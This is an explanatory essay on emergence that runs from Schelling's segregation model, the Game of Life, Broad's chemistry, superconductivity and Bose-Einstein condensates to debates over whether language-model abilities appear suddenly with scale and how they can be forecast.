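Young's variant differed slightly from Schelling's game. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* credits Brandt, Immorlica, Kamath and Kleinberg with the first rigorous analysis of the original, in *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (2012). Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye published further proofs in *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* (2013).

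These theorems raise an awkward question for Bedau's definition. If separation was emergent because people could derive it only by simulation, did it stop being emergent when somebody proved a theorem? Bedau answers that a new short cut changes only which properties we think are weakly emergent. If a short cut to a result exists, it already existed in 1971, and anyone who called the result weakly emergent was mistaken.

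This is consistent, but the answer depends on what the theorem covers. Young's theorem describes what usually happens in the long run, whereas Bedau requires a derivation to be exact and certain. The theorem does not show where the boundaries between blocks will fall in a particular row, and moving the coins may still be the only way to derive the blocks of 8, 15, 10, 15, 16 and 6. The formation of these six blocks could therefore be weakly emergent even if the separation of the two kinds is not.

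Bedau concedes that we generally have no proof that a short cut does not exist, but thinks that claims of weak emergence can still have good empirical support. Much of that support is just that nobody has found a short cut yet. This may be weak evidence, since people studied Schelling's model by simulation for 27 years before Young's book.

### The Game of Life and the limits of calculation

We have stronger reasons to think short cuts are scarce in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and people first played with counters on a board. Every square has eight neighbours. A counter stays if it has two or three neighbouring counters, and otherwise the player removes it. An empty square gains a counter if exactly three of its neighbours have one.

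Some patterns are easy to work out. Four counters in a two-by-two block never change, because each has three neighbours and no empty square next to the block has more than two. Three counters in a line alternate between horizontal and vertical.

Other patterns are much harder to predict. The R pentomino starts with five counters, but it grows irregularly and throws off gliders, the travelling shapes described earlier, and it is not obvious whether it will grow forever. Bedau reports that it settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 squares, and that as far as anyone knows the only way to find this out is to play the game. Even then, somebody has to recognise that the pieces left over can only stay still or repeat.

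The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome in fewer steps than the process itself takes. The growth of the bacteria is reducible, because the formula gives their number without counting. The R pentomino appears to be irreducible, though no one has proved it.

A problem is undecidable if no single method can give the right answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Suppose a method always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program that applies the method to its own code, runs forever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the method cannot exist.

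The Game of Life has the same problem. As Bedau explains, streams of gliders can carry signals, and other patterns can combine those signals as computer circuits do. Conway proved that such patterns can carry out any computation, so no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

This is a limit in principle, so faster computers would not remove it, but it does not apply to every question about the board. Anyone can find the state of the board after a million steps by simulating a million steps. Many particular patterns, such as the square of four counters, are also easy to settle. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that the halting problem does not rule out several methods that each work for a broad class of cases.

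The limit also depends on the board being infinite. A finite board has a finite number of arrangements, so a game with fixed rules must eventually stop or start repeating itself, and a long enough simulation will show which. The same is true of Schelling's coins if they always move in a fixed order, so undecidability doesn't prevent us from predicting what they will do.

### Predicting less precisely

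Tabatabaei Ghomi examines several precise definitions of computational irreducibility and concludes that each rules out only predictions that meet the highest standards. It may be impossible to predict every case, or to predict infinitely far ahead, or with perfect precision, but people can still make good ordinary predictions.

One of his examples is finding the shortest route that visits each of 100 towns once and returns to the start. A computer that used every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to find the exact answer by known methods. But computers can quickly find fairly short routes, which are good enough for most travellers.

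Systems like the Game of Life can also become predictable when described less precisely. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites a 2006 result by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld about rows of black and white cells, where the colour of each new cell depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation, and Wolfram considers it irreducible.

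Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained such systems by merging groups of neighbouring cells into larger cells. They found that some irreducible systems then followed a simpler rule whose results are easy to predict. Rule 110, for example, can turn into rule 0.

That example also shows that a coarse description is useful only if it keeps the details somebody wants to know. Rule 0 makes every cell white whatever came before, so its output is trivial to predict but reveals very little about the original row.

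Schelling's model does well by this standard. Schelling found that the order of moves greatly affected where the counters ended up, but had much less effect on the general character of the result. Different random rows of 70 produced between five and eight blocks, most often six. After a few trials, someone could predict roughly how many blocks a new row would form, but not where they would be. Most people who ask about segregation want to know how separated a city will become, and the rough prediction is enough for that.

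Bedau describes similar cases among variants of the Game of Life. If counters need exactly three neighbours both to appear and to survive, every starting pattern soon collapses into a few small pieces. If they need exactly two, almost every pattern spreads in a disorderly mess. Bedau counts both variants as weakly emergent because only simulation will give the exact arrangement. He does not count these general laws as derivations, since people learned them by watching many games.

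Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks this leaves Bedau with a dilemma. If weak emergence means that exact and complete prediction is impossible without simulation, every physical system qualifies, because no scientific prediction is exact. Even a real pendulum does not follow its formula perfectly. If a good approximation counts as prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that a system is unpredictable.

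The objection is convincing for real neighbourhoods, where nobody can measure everything exactly or needs to, but less so for the Game of Life. Each square in the game is either occupied or empty, so exact prediction makes sense, and changing a single square can change everything that follows. Bedau's definition identifies a real difference between the R pentomino and the square of four counters, but it does not show that anything outside such games is unpredictable.

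### Excluding patterns that are only a mess

Under Bedau's definition, the disorderly mess produced by one variant of the Game of Life counts as emergent if only simulation can derive it. Most people would not call a random scatter of counters emergent, since it has no system-level pattern worth explaining.

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, proposes as a second condition that the system-level state must be compressible. This means that a complete description of it can be shorter than a list of the state of every part.

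Describing the random row of 70 people that Schelling started with takes about 70 bits (binary digits), one for each person. Describing the final row takes only the lengths of its six blocks and the kind of person that comes first. Each length is below 32, so it fits in five bits, and the first kind takes one more bit, for a total of 31. Unlike a typical random row, the separated row is compressible.

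The proposal fits the ordinary use of "emergent" better than Bedau's definition does, and it does not depend on whether anyone is surprised. But it does not exclude every disorderly pattern. Suppose one covering thousands of squares grew from five counters. The instruction "Start with these five counters and apply the rules 1,000 times" describes it completely and briefly, so it is compressible too. To exclude it, Berenstain would need to limit the work needed to reconstruct a pattern from its description. The limit would have to allow "six blocks of these lengths" but not 1,000 rounds of the game, and it is not obvious where between the two it should fall.

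## Compounds, superconductors and cold gases

Schelling knew the rules for his coins because he chose them, but scientists who study matter have to discover its rules. For a long time nobody knew whether the rules for single atoms were enough to derive what atoms do together.

### Silver chloride and the archangel

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, pointed out that someone who has never seen a clock can predict how it will behave from its construction and the general laws of springs and wheels, because other objects obey the same laws. The prediction requires knowing how the parts behave separately and also a law for combining their effects. That law does not follow from the parts' separate behaviour. Two taps may each deliver a known amount of water per minute, but if one pipe supplies both, they deliver less than the sum when opened together. In mechanics, one law of combination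 has worked for every system anyone has tried, so people forget that they are relying on it.

Broad knew of no such law in chemistry. A chemist who knew everything about silver, chlorine and all their other compounds would still have to study samples of silver chloride to learn its properties. Chemists knew some narrower regularities, such as that a certain grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen atoms makes a compound acidic, but they had discovered each of these by comparing actual compounds.

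Broad used "emergent" to mean what Chalmers calls "strongly emergent". The parts still determine an emergent property, since the same elements in the same arrangement always produce silver chloride.

Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who could see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks, to set aside human limitations. If the properties of compounds are emergent, even the archangel could not predict those of silver chloride without observing a sample. Broad thought chemistry the most plausible example of emergence, but added "so far as we know". He thought it very probable that all atoms consist of the same charged particles. If a single law also governed how the particles' effects combine, the archangel could deduce nearly all of chemistry.

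### The missing law

Physicists found that law almost immediately. Erwin Schrödinger's equation of 1926 applies to any collection of electrons and nuclei, and in 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to calculate how two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. When the atoms are close together, each electron can be near either nucleus. Negative charge builds up between the nuclei and attracts both, which holds the molecule together. Their rough calculation gave about two-thirds of the bond's measured strength, and by 1933 a longer calculation came within about 1% of the measured value. The same equation applies to silver chloride, but the calculation is much harder because a silver atom and a chlorine atom together have 64 electrons.

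The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that these advances brought down British Emergentism, the tradition that ran from Mill to Broad, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely agrees. In *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, Hilbert and Sartenaer say they think this account is bad history. They found many philosophical attacks on emergentism from the 1920s and 1930s, but no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious problem for it. One common objection was that people had learned the laws of motion from experience too, so Broad had no good reason to treat chemistry differently. Some biologists welcomed quantum theory as support for emergence, and Niels Bohr, one of the theory's founders, thought physics could not explain life.

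They make a good case about what changed philosophers' minds, but they deliberately leave open whether McLaughlin was right that emergentism is false. McLaughlin was largely right about Broad's main example, whatever people thought at the time, because the new theory supplied the law of combination that Broad had found missing.

### What a defender of strong emergence can still hold

Broad wrote that even if chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia and its effects on the nose and nerves, but could not know what it smells like without smelling it or being told. Quantum mechanics does not affect this exception. Chalmers makes the same argument about the colour-blind scientist. The argument concerns conscious experience, so it does not support emergence in silver chloride.

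Some philosophers still defend emergence within chemistry. They start from the problem that nobody can strictly derive a molecule's structure from quantum mechanics, which Scerri (2024) discusses in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure*. Two compounds can consist of exactly the same atoms in different arrangements, as in Broad's example of acetone and propionaldehyde, which each have three carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen. The full quantum equation is identical for both because it includes only the particles and the forces between them. Chemists normally get different answers by putting the positions of the nuclei into the calculation themselves.

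This shows that the list of particles is not enough. The starting state is also needed, just as predicting a planet's position requires knowing where it started as well as its mass. Here the starting state includes how somebody made the compound, which determines which of the two is in the flask. The equation allows both arrangements, and a chemist who knows the starting state can calculate the properties of either. A defender can reply that the equation, taken strictly, favours a blend of arrangements over any definite one, and that explaining why we see definite molecules takes further assumptions about their surroundings. That is a real gap in the derivation, but Broad made the much stronger claim that chemists can learn about a compound only by examining it.

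### Mercury in 1911

Superconductivity is the complete loss of electrical resistance that some materials undergo below a certain temperature. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in Leiden in 1911, three years after he first liquefied helium. His laboratory notebooks, which Dirk van Delft and Peter Kes deciphered for Physics Today (2010), show that he was looking for zero resistance, though the discovery is usually described as an accident.

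Physicists disagreed at the time about what happens to a metal's electrical resistance near absolute zero (0 kelvin, or −273 °C). Lord Kelvin thought that the electrons would stop moving, so the resistance would become infinite. In December 1910 Kamerlingh Onnes found that the resistance of platinum levelled off below 4.25 kelvin, which refuted Kelvin's prediction. He concluded that impurities caused the remaining resistance and that a pure enough metal would have none. Mercury was easy to purify, so he tried it. On 8 April 1911, at about 3 kelvin, he recorded its resistance as "practically zero", as he had predicted.

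In May, his team let the mercury warm up slowly and was surprised by the result. His theory implied a gradual change, but just above 4.2 kelvin the resistance rose almost 400-fold within a tenth of a degree. Later he mixed other metals into the mercury, and the resistance still vanished. He noted that he might have saved much of the time he had spent purifying it. He had predicted the right result for the wrong reason, and nobody had foreseen the new state of matter he found.

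### How a superconductor works

In an ordinary wire, electrons lose energy when they bounce off impurities and vibrating atoms. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained in 1957 how a superconductor avoids this. An electron moving through a metal pulls the positively charged atoms around it slightly closer together. The atoms are heavy and return slowly, so the electron briefly leaves a trail of extra positive charge behind it. This charge attracts a second electron, and the two form a loose pair.

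Single electrons cannot share a quantum state, but pairs of electrons can. *From the origin of life to pandemics* explains that the pairs all settle into the same lowest-energy state. An impurity can no longer deflect a single electron, because that would break a pair, and at low temperatures there is too little energy to do so. The current then flows without loss. Superconductivity is a property of the whole, since a single electron cannot be superconducting.

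Nobody could have explained superconductivity in 1911. *Failed theories of superconductivity* (2010) calls the task hopeless before the quantum mechanics of 1925–26, and describes failed attempts by Bohr, Einstein, Lev Landau, Felix Bloch and several others. After 1926 physicists had the laws they needed, but they still took three decades to find an explanation.

The theory itself shows one reason for the delay. In its simplest form, the temperature at which a metal becomes superconducting is

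T = 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/g)

where g is the strength of the attraction between electrons and Θ is a temperature that measures how fast the atoms vibrate. Suppose Θ is 100 kelvin. If g is 0.3, T is about 4 kelvin. If g is 0.2, T is less than 0.8 kelvin. A modest error in the attraction therefore produces a large error in the prediction. Physicists also usually handle a weak force by starting without it and adding a series of small corrections. For this formula every one of those corrections is exactly zero, so the usual method would never have revealed superconductivity.

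Physicists got some of the clues from experiments. In 1950, they found that heavier isotopes of mercury become superconducting at slightly lower temperatures, which suggested that the movement of the atoms mattered. Ross McKenzie's review of emergence across the sciences, *Emergence*, uses superconductivity as an example of "post-diction", because the people who explained it already knew what they had to explain.

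### A state of matter predicted seventy years early

Einstein failed to explain superconductivity, as *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919-1922* recounts. A few years later he correctly predicted the Bose-Einstein condensate, another collective state of matter, which no one had yet seen.

In 1924 the Indian physicist Satyendra Nath Bose sent Einstein a paper with a new way of counting particles of light. Suppose ten particles can each be in one of two states. If they behaved like numbered balls, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely arrangements, and only one would have all ten in the first state. Bose treated the particles as truly identical, so only the number in each state matters. This leaves 11 equally likely arrangements, and the chance that all ten are in the first state rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 11.

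Einstein applied this counting to a gas of atoms, and it works for atoms whose protons, neutrons and electrons add up to an even number. He showed that at any given temperature the higher-energy states can hold only a limited number of these atoms. If the gas contains more, the rest must collect in the lowest-energy state. We now call this Bose-Einstein condensation. Einstein published the prediction in 1925, although he wrote to a friend that he was not sure it was true.

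The prediction took seventy years to test because almost every substance becomes a liquid or a solid long before it is cold enough. Atoms in a very thin gas rarely meet, so they can stay a gas for a while, but thinning the gas also lowers its condensation temperature to less than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero. Physicists first had to learn to slow atoms with lasers, hold them in magnetic traps and let the fastest ones escape. In June 1995, Eric Cornell, Carl Wieman and colleagues in Boulder, Colorado, produced a condensate of about 2,000 rubidium atoms.

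### Working out the temperature

Atoms in a magnetic trap swing back and forth like a marble in a bowl. If they swing f times a second, their permitted energies are hf apart, where h is Planck's constant. At temperature T an atom typically has an energy of about kT in each direction (k is Boltzmann's constant), so it can reach about kT/hf levels in each of three directions, or (kT/hf)³ states in all. The exact calculation shows that these states are full when the number of atoms, N, is 1.2 times that. Solving for the temperature gives

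T = 0.94 × (hf/k) × N^(1/3)

In 1996 the Boulder group tested this formula with about 40,000 rubidium atoms. Their trap made the atoms swing roughly 370 times a second in one direction and 130 times a second in the other two. The formula uses the geometric mean of the three frequencies:

- f = (370 × 130 × 130)^(1/3), which is about 184 per second.
- h/k is 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin-seconds, so hf/k is about 8.8 billionths of a kelvin.
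- The cube root of 40,000 is about 34.2.
- T is therefore 0.94 × 8.8 × 34.2, or about 280 billionths of a kelvin.

The group found that the gas condensed at 94% of the temperature the formula gives, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points. The formula assumes a very large number of atoms that exert no forces on one another. Corrections for the limited number of atoms and for the slight repulsion between rubidium atoms each lower the predicted temperature by a few per cent, which accounts for the difference.

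The condensate can be called emergent even though its atoms exert no forces on one another, because they still do not behave independently. At half the condensation temperature, about ten of 40,000 independent atoms would be in the lowest state at any moment, whereas Bose's counting gives 35,000. That difference comes entirely from the presence of other identical atoms, so the condensate is a property of the whole gas.

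### From the laws to the world

The best-known argument that physicists cannot work upwards from basic laws comes from the American physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denies that anyone who knows them can therefore "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". His title became a slogan that AI researchers later borrowed.

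One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics favour neither side of the hydrogens, and the nitrogen passes back and forth through them about 30 billion times a second. In hydrogen phosphide, a similar but heavier molecule, this happens a tenth as often. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and never turns itself inside out. Living things make sugar that twists in only one direction, although the laws allow both equally. Anderson uses the term broken symmetry for the way large objects settle into one of several arrangements that are equivalent under the laws. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* concludes that obeying a law is not the same as being determined by it.

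Anderson considers superconductivity the most spectacular case of broken symmetry, and he cites the thirty-year delay as evidence of how hard it is to derive such states. The delay is evidence about what physicists could do in practice, but it gives no reason to think that the archangel would have struggled.

Laughlin and Pines go further in *The Theory of Everything* (2000). They point out that the quantum equation governing ordinary matter is known, but nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. If describing one particle takes 1,000 numbers, describing ten takes 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, which is more than any computer could store. They argue that nobody could work out a system's emergent rules from its equation without experiments.

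Laughlin and Pines also claim that some properties cannot be deduced from the equation at all. Their evidence is that certain measurements on superconductors are exact, whatever impurities the sample contains, while every calculation from the equation is approximate. This does not follow, because physicists can derive exact results from the symmetries of an equation they cannot solve, just as we can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even without adding up any particular pair. Laughlin and Pines themselves explain the exact measurements by broken symmetry.

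### The condensate as a test

Laughlin and Pines list atomic condensates among their emergent states. Yet Einstein was in nearly the same position as the person in the locked room. He predicted that a condensate would form, and roughly under what conditions, without having one to examine.

They could fairly answer that he began with an imaginary gas whose atoms exert no forces, not with the full equation for rubidium. According to *Emergence*, this simplification helped greatly, and every successful prediction of a new state of matter has started from a simplified model rather than the full equation for a particular material. The full equation would have been a poor guide because rubidium that cold should be a solid metal, and the gas survives only because its atoms rarely meet.

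Anderson, Laughlin and Pines are right that physicists seldom predict a new state of matter by calculation from the complete laws alone. But a physicist who guesses correctly which details to leave out can still predict one. Prediction is harder when the parts affect one another strongly. Helium becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, at 2.2 kelvin. Nobody predicted this from Einstein's theory, although London recognised the connection in 1938. Physics Today reports that Kamerlingh Onnes's team had seen signs of the change on the day they first cooled mercury, without realising what it was.

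Once a theory exists, predictions become much easier. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a graduate student, used the new theory of superconductivity to predict that a current would flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier without any voltage. Experimenters confirmed this within a year. Anderson doubts that Josephson would have found the effect without understanding the broken symmetry.

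In 2017 theorists calculated that a compound with ten hydrogen atoms for each lanthanum atom, which nobody had yet made, would superconduct near room temperature under enormous pressure. Two years later experimenters reported superconductivity in it at about 250 kelvin (−23 °C). Broad had thought that chemists could not predict a compound's properties before examining it, and in 1911, when superconductivity was discovered in mercury, nobody could have predicted it in any material. Superconductivity is just as emergent in the lanthanum compound as in mercury, but by 2017 physicists had a theory that let them predict it.

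## Language models that gain an ability suddenly as they grow

The physicists who predicted superconductivity in the lanthanum compound had a theory of how it arises. AI developers have no comparable theory of language models, so they mostly extrapolate from smaller models to estimate what a larger one will be able to do.

A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training sets the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. A model's scale is its number of parameters and the amounts of text and computation used to train it.

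Developers measure how badly a model predicts text by its loss. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. The average loss over a great many tokens falls smoothly as scale increases, roughly according to this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters on the right are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If a is 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the second term. Wei, Tay and colleagues noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that such curves have held while scale grew more than ten-million-fold, but they studied abilities that do not follow a smooth curve.

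### Three-digit addition

In 2020 OpenAI, an American AI company, tested several sizes of a model called GPT-3 on simple sums. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added two three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was correct 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, was correct 80% of the time. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) used these figures to argue that a model's general performance can be predictable while a particular ability is not. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a single day.

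Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it could not have been predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their definition compares small models with large ones, whereas the word usually compares a whole with its parts. If the ability to add had improved steadily with scale, it would not count as emergent, even though no single parameter can add. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists several other definitions, including one by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that requires evidence from inside the model.

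People also wrongly predicted that scale would not help. In one test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected a flaw in its design and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times as much computation, later did clearly better than guessing.

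Different models can gain the same ability at different sizes. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tests on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance while two models more than twice its size did not. They thought PaLM's better training data might be one reason. Someone who plotted scores against size alone could therefore get the threshold badly wrong.

### How scoring can produce a jump

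*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a model that gets four of five digits right scores the same as one that gets none right.

Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵, and the average number of wrong digits is 5 × (1 − p).

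| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each digit rises from 20% to 50% has learned a lot about addition. But on a test of 100 sums, the number it gets right would probably rise only from zero to about three. The next improvement, from 50% to 90% per digit, would look like a sudden breakthrough.

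The same calculation works backwards. If GPT-3's errors on three-digit answers were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. That would still be a large improvement, but it would start well above zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Even the smallest models did slightly better than chance under the strict score once they were asked many more questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the researchers found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

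They acknowledged that a model's errors on different digits are not independent. OpenAI's results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) show how much this matters. If the largest GPT-3 got 93% of digits right whatever the length of the sum, it should have solved about 75% of four-digit sums and 69% of five-digit sums. It actually solved about 25% and 10%. The calculation explains why a jump can appear, but it does not reliably predict how well a model will do on a harder problem.

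*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that averaging over easy and hard questions can hide gradual progress, just as scoring can. It recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears with other scores, in separate groups of questions and with differently worded prompts.

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The scoring argument does not support this claim, because it concerns whether an ability grows suddenly. An ability that grows gradually can still belong to the whole network without belonging to any single parameter.

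It also does not show that anyone could have predicted the jump, because Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after all the models existed. Wei and colleagues had found in 2022 that on six tests small models were gradually giving the correct answers higher probabilities, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise.

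### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the scoring argument fully ruled out emergence. The best evidence for their view at the time came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of texts and compared each model's loss with its results on twelve tests.

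Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, such as answering questions about a given article, results improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions using the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount. This probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of jump on two tests scored by probability. They added that in practice people often care about the all-or-nothing result. For example, a program that is 95% correct may still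 not run.

One smooth score, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to each option, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make jumps disappear in LaMDA, another Google model. But the score can improve without the model getting better at choosing the right answer. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 25% gets 0.75, though it is no better at telling which option is right. Some of LaMDA's smooth progress may have been of this kind.

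Plotting abilities against loss makes part of the forecast easier, because developers can predict a model's loss before training it. But they also need to know the loss at which an ability appears, and Du and colleagues learned the threshold of 2.2 only from models whose loss had already fallen below it.

### The same training with a different result

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found a problem with both sides of the dispute. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in size and random seed, a number that determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples. They trained the models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

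At many sizes, some models did well and the rest failed almost completely. The share that did well rose gradually with size. Suppose that share is 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. If someone trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, which would suggest that the ability appears suddenly at the third size. With other random seeds, it might seem to appear at the second or the fourth.

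The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring did not create them. There was also a real threshold, since no model below a certain size succeeded. A researcher with one model per size would have placed the threshold well above that, at the size where most models succeeded.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues took two existing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of each with random values and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the retrained copies of the smaller model again split into two groups, while those of the larger one always scored at least as well as guessing. However, the two groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much simpler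 skill than knowing the answers.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten training runs at each of several model sizes and found that the same ability could appear at quite different points in training. It never appeared in some of the smallest models, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. The average over many runs was therefore more predictable than any single run.

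None of this makes an ability unpredictable in principle. The seed is part of the starting state, and someone who had the seed, the training program and the text could find the result by running the program. But that would mean training the model, just as simulating Schelling's game with coins on a table means playing it. A useful forecast has to come from a method that takes less computation than training.

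### Forecasting an ability from smaller models

The best-known early success was OpenAI's 2023 forecast of how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. The company extrapolated from smaller models, and according to Snell and colleagues the forecast spanned a thousandfold increase in computation. But the smaller models could already solve some of the problems, which gave OpenAI a trend to extrapolate. Forecasting an ability is harder when every existing model still performs at chance.

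Snell and colleagues found a way to predict these sudden gains a short way ahead. They fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, in this case examples of the test itself. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than usual, and the more examples they get, the weaker the models can be.

In an invented case, an ability might appear at a loss of 2.3 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, at 2.2 after 500 and at 2.1 after 50. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers the required loss by 0.1. With five examples, about as many as a user might include in a question to an ordinary model, the ability should therefore appear at a loss of about 2.0. The actual formula allows for a curve:

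Loss at which the ability appears = k × (log D)^α + C

D is the number of examples, and the researchers estimate k, α and C from the fine-tuned models.

The researchers made their estimates from a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at many points during its training, and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability appeared. The method could forecast abilities that appeared at up to about four times the computation used so far on exam questions and mathematical word problems, but only about twice on commonsense questions and on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

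These predictions were about larger models that already existed. Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast, about difficult programming problems that no version of Meta's LLaMA 2 could solve. They estimated that models would start solving them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion, so they could not check the estimate.

More recent studies disagree about how reliable such forecasts are. The most pessimistic, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a clear trend.

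Small changes in method could also change the curve. On one set of commonsense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different model design and a different number of answer options. A forecaster with only the first study would have had little reason to expect the second result.

Several later studies used better methods and made more accurate forecasts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecast the accuracy of models that used up to 6.7 times more computation, with an average error below 3 percentage points. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to make the forecasts. The network's average error over 66 tests was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

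*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 steps of a training run to forecast accuracy after 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a forecast from a measure designed for that test was off by 0.3 percentage points, while a forecast from the loss was off by 9.

These results are impressive, but mostly for the easier task. The 2025 study fitted its curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. The neural network extends a record of earlier scores, and would have little to extend if those scores came from pure guessing. HellaSwag was one of the eight tests on which Du and colleagues had seen steady improvement from the start. So the studies do not really contradict Lourie, Hu and Cho, who had included tests with sudden jumps.

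Experimenters may also have caused some of the irregular curves. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, showed that small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as how much the parameters change at each step. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each size, they saw no regular relation between scale and loss. With 256 combinations, the relation was accurate even for models with 4 million parameters, so researchers can study how loss depends on scale with less computation. But they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate, and that abilities can be hard to predict even though models with equal loss have equal abilities.

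Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that an ability is about to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed. Each model learned to continue a repeated pattern, so that after reading "A B" it predicts B the next time it meets A. To do this, a model first needs a component that tracks which token came just before. The time this component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models gained the ability, typically about 15% of the training run in advance.

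The sign could mislead, though. In an artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons, it appeared in all ten models that the researchers had prevented from gaining the ability. A stricter rule that combined several signs gave no false alarms. But this approach requires knowing which ability to look for and what comes before it, and researchers know this for only a few simple abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still concludes that the kind of extrapolation that works for loss does not work for sudden transitions.

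### The trend and the particular ability

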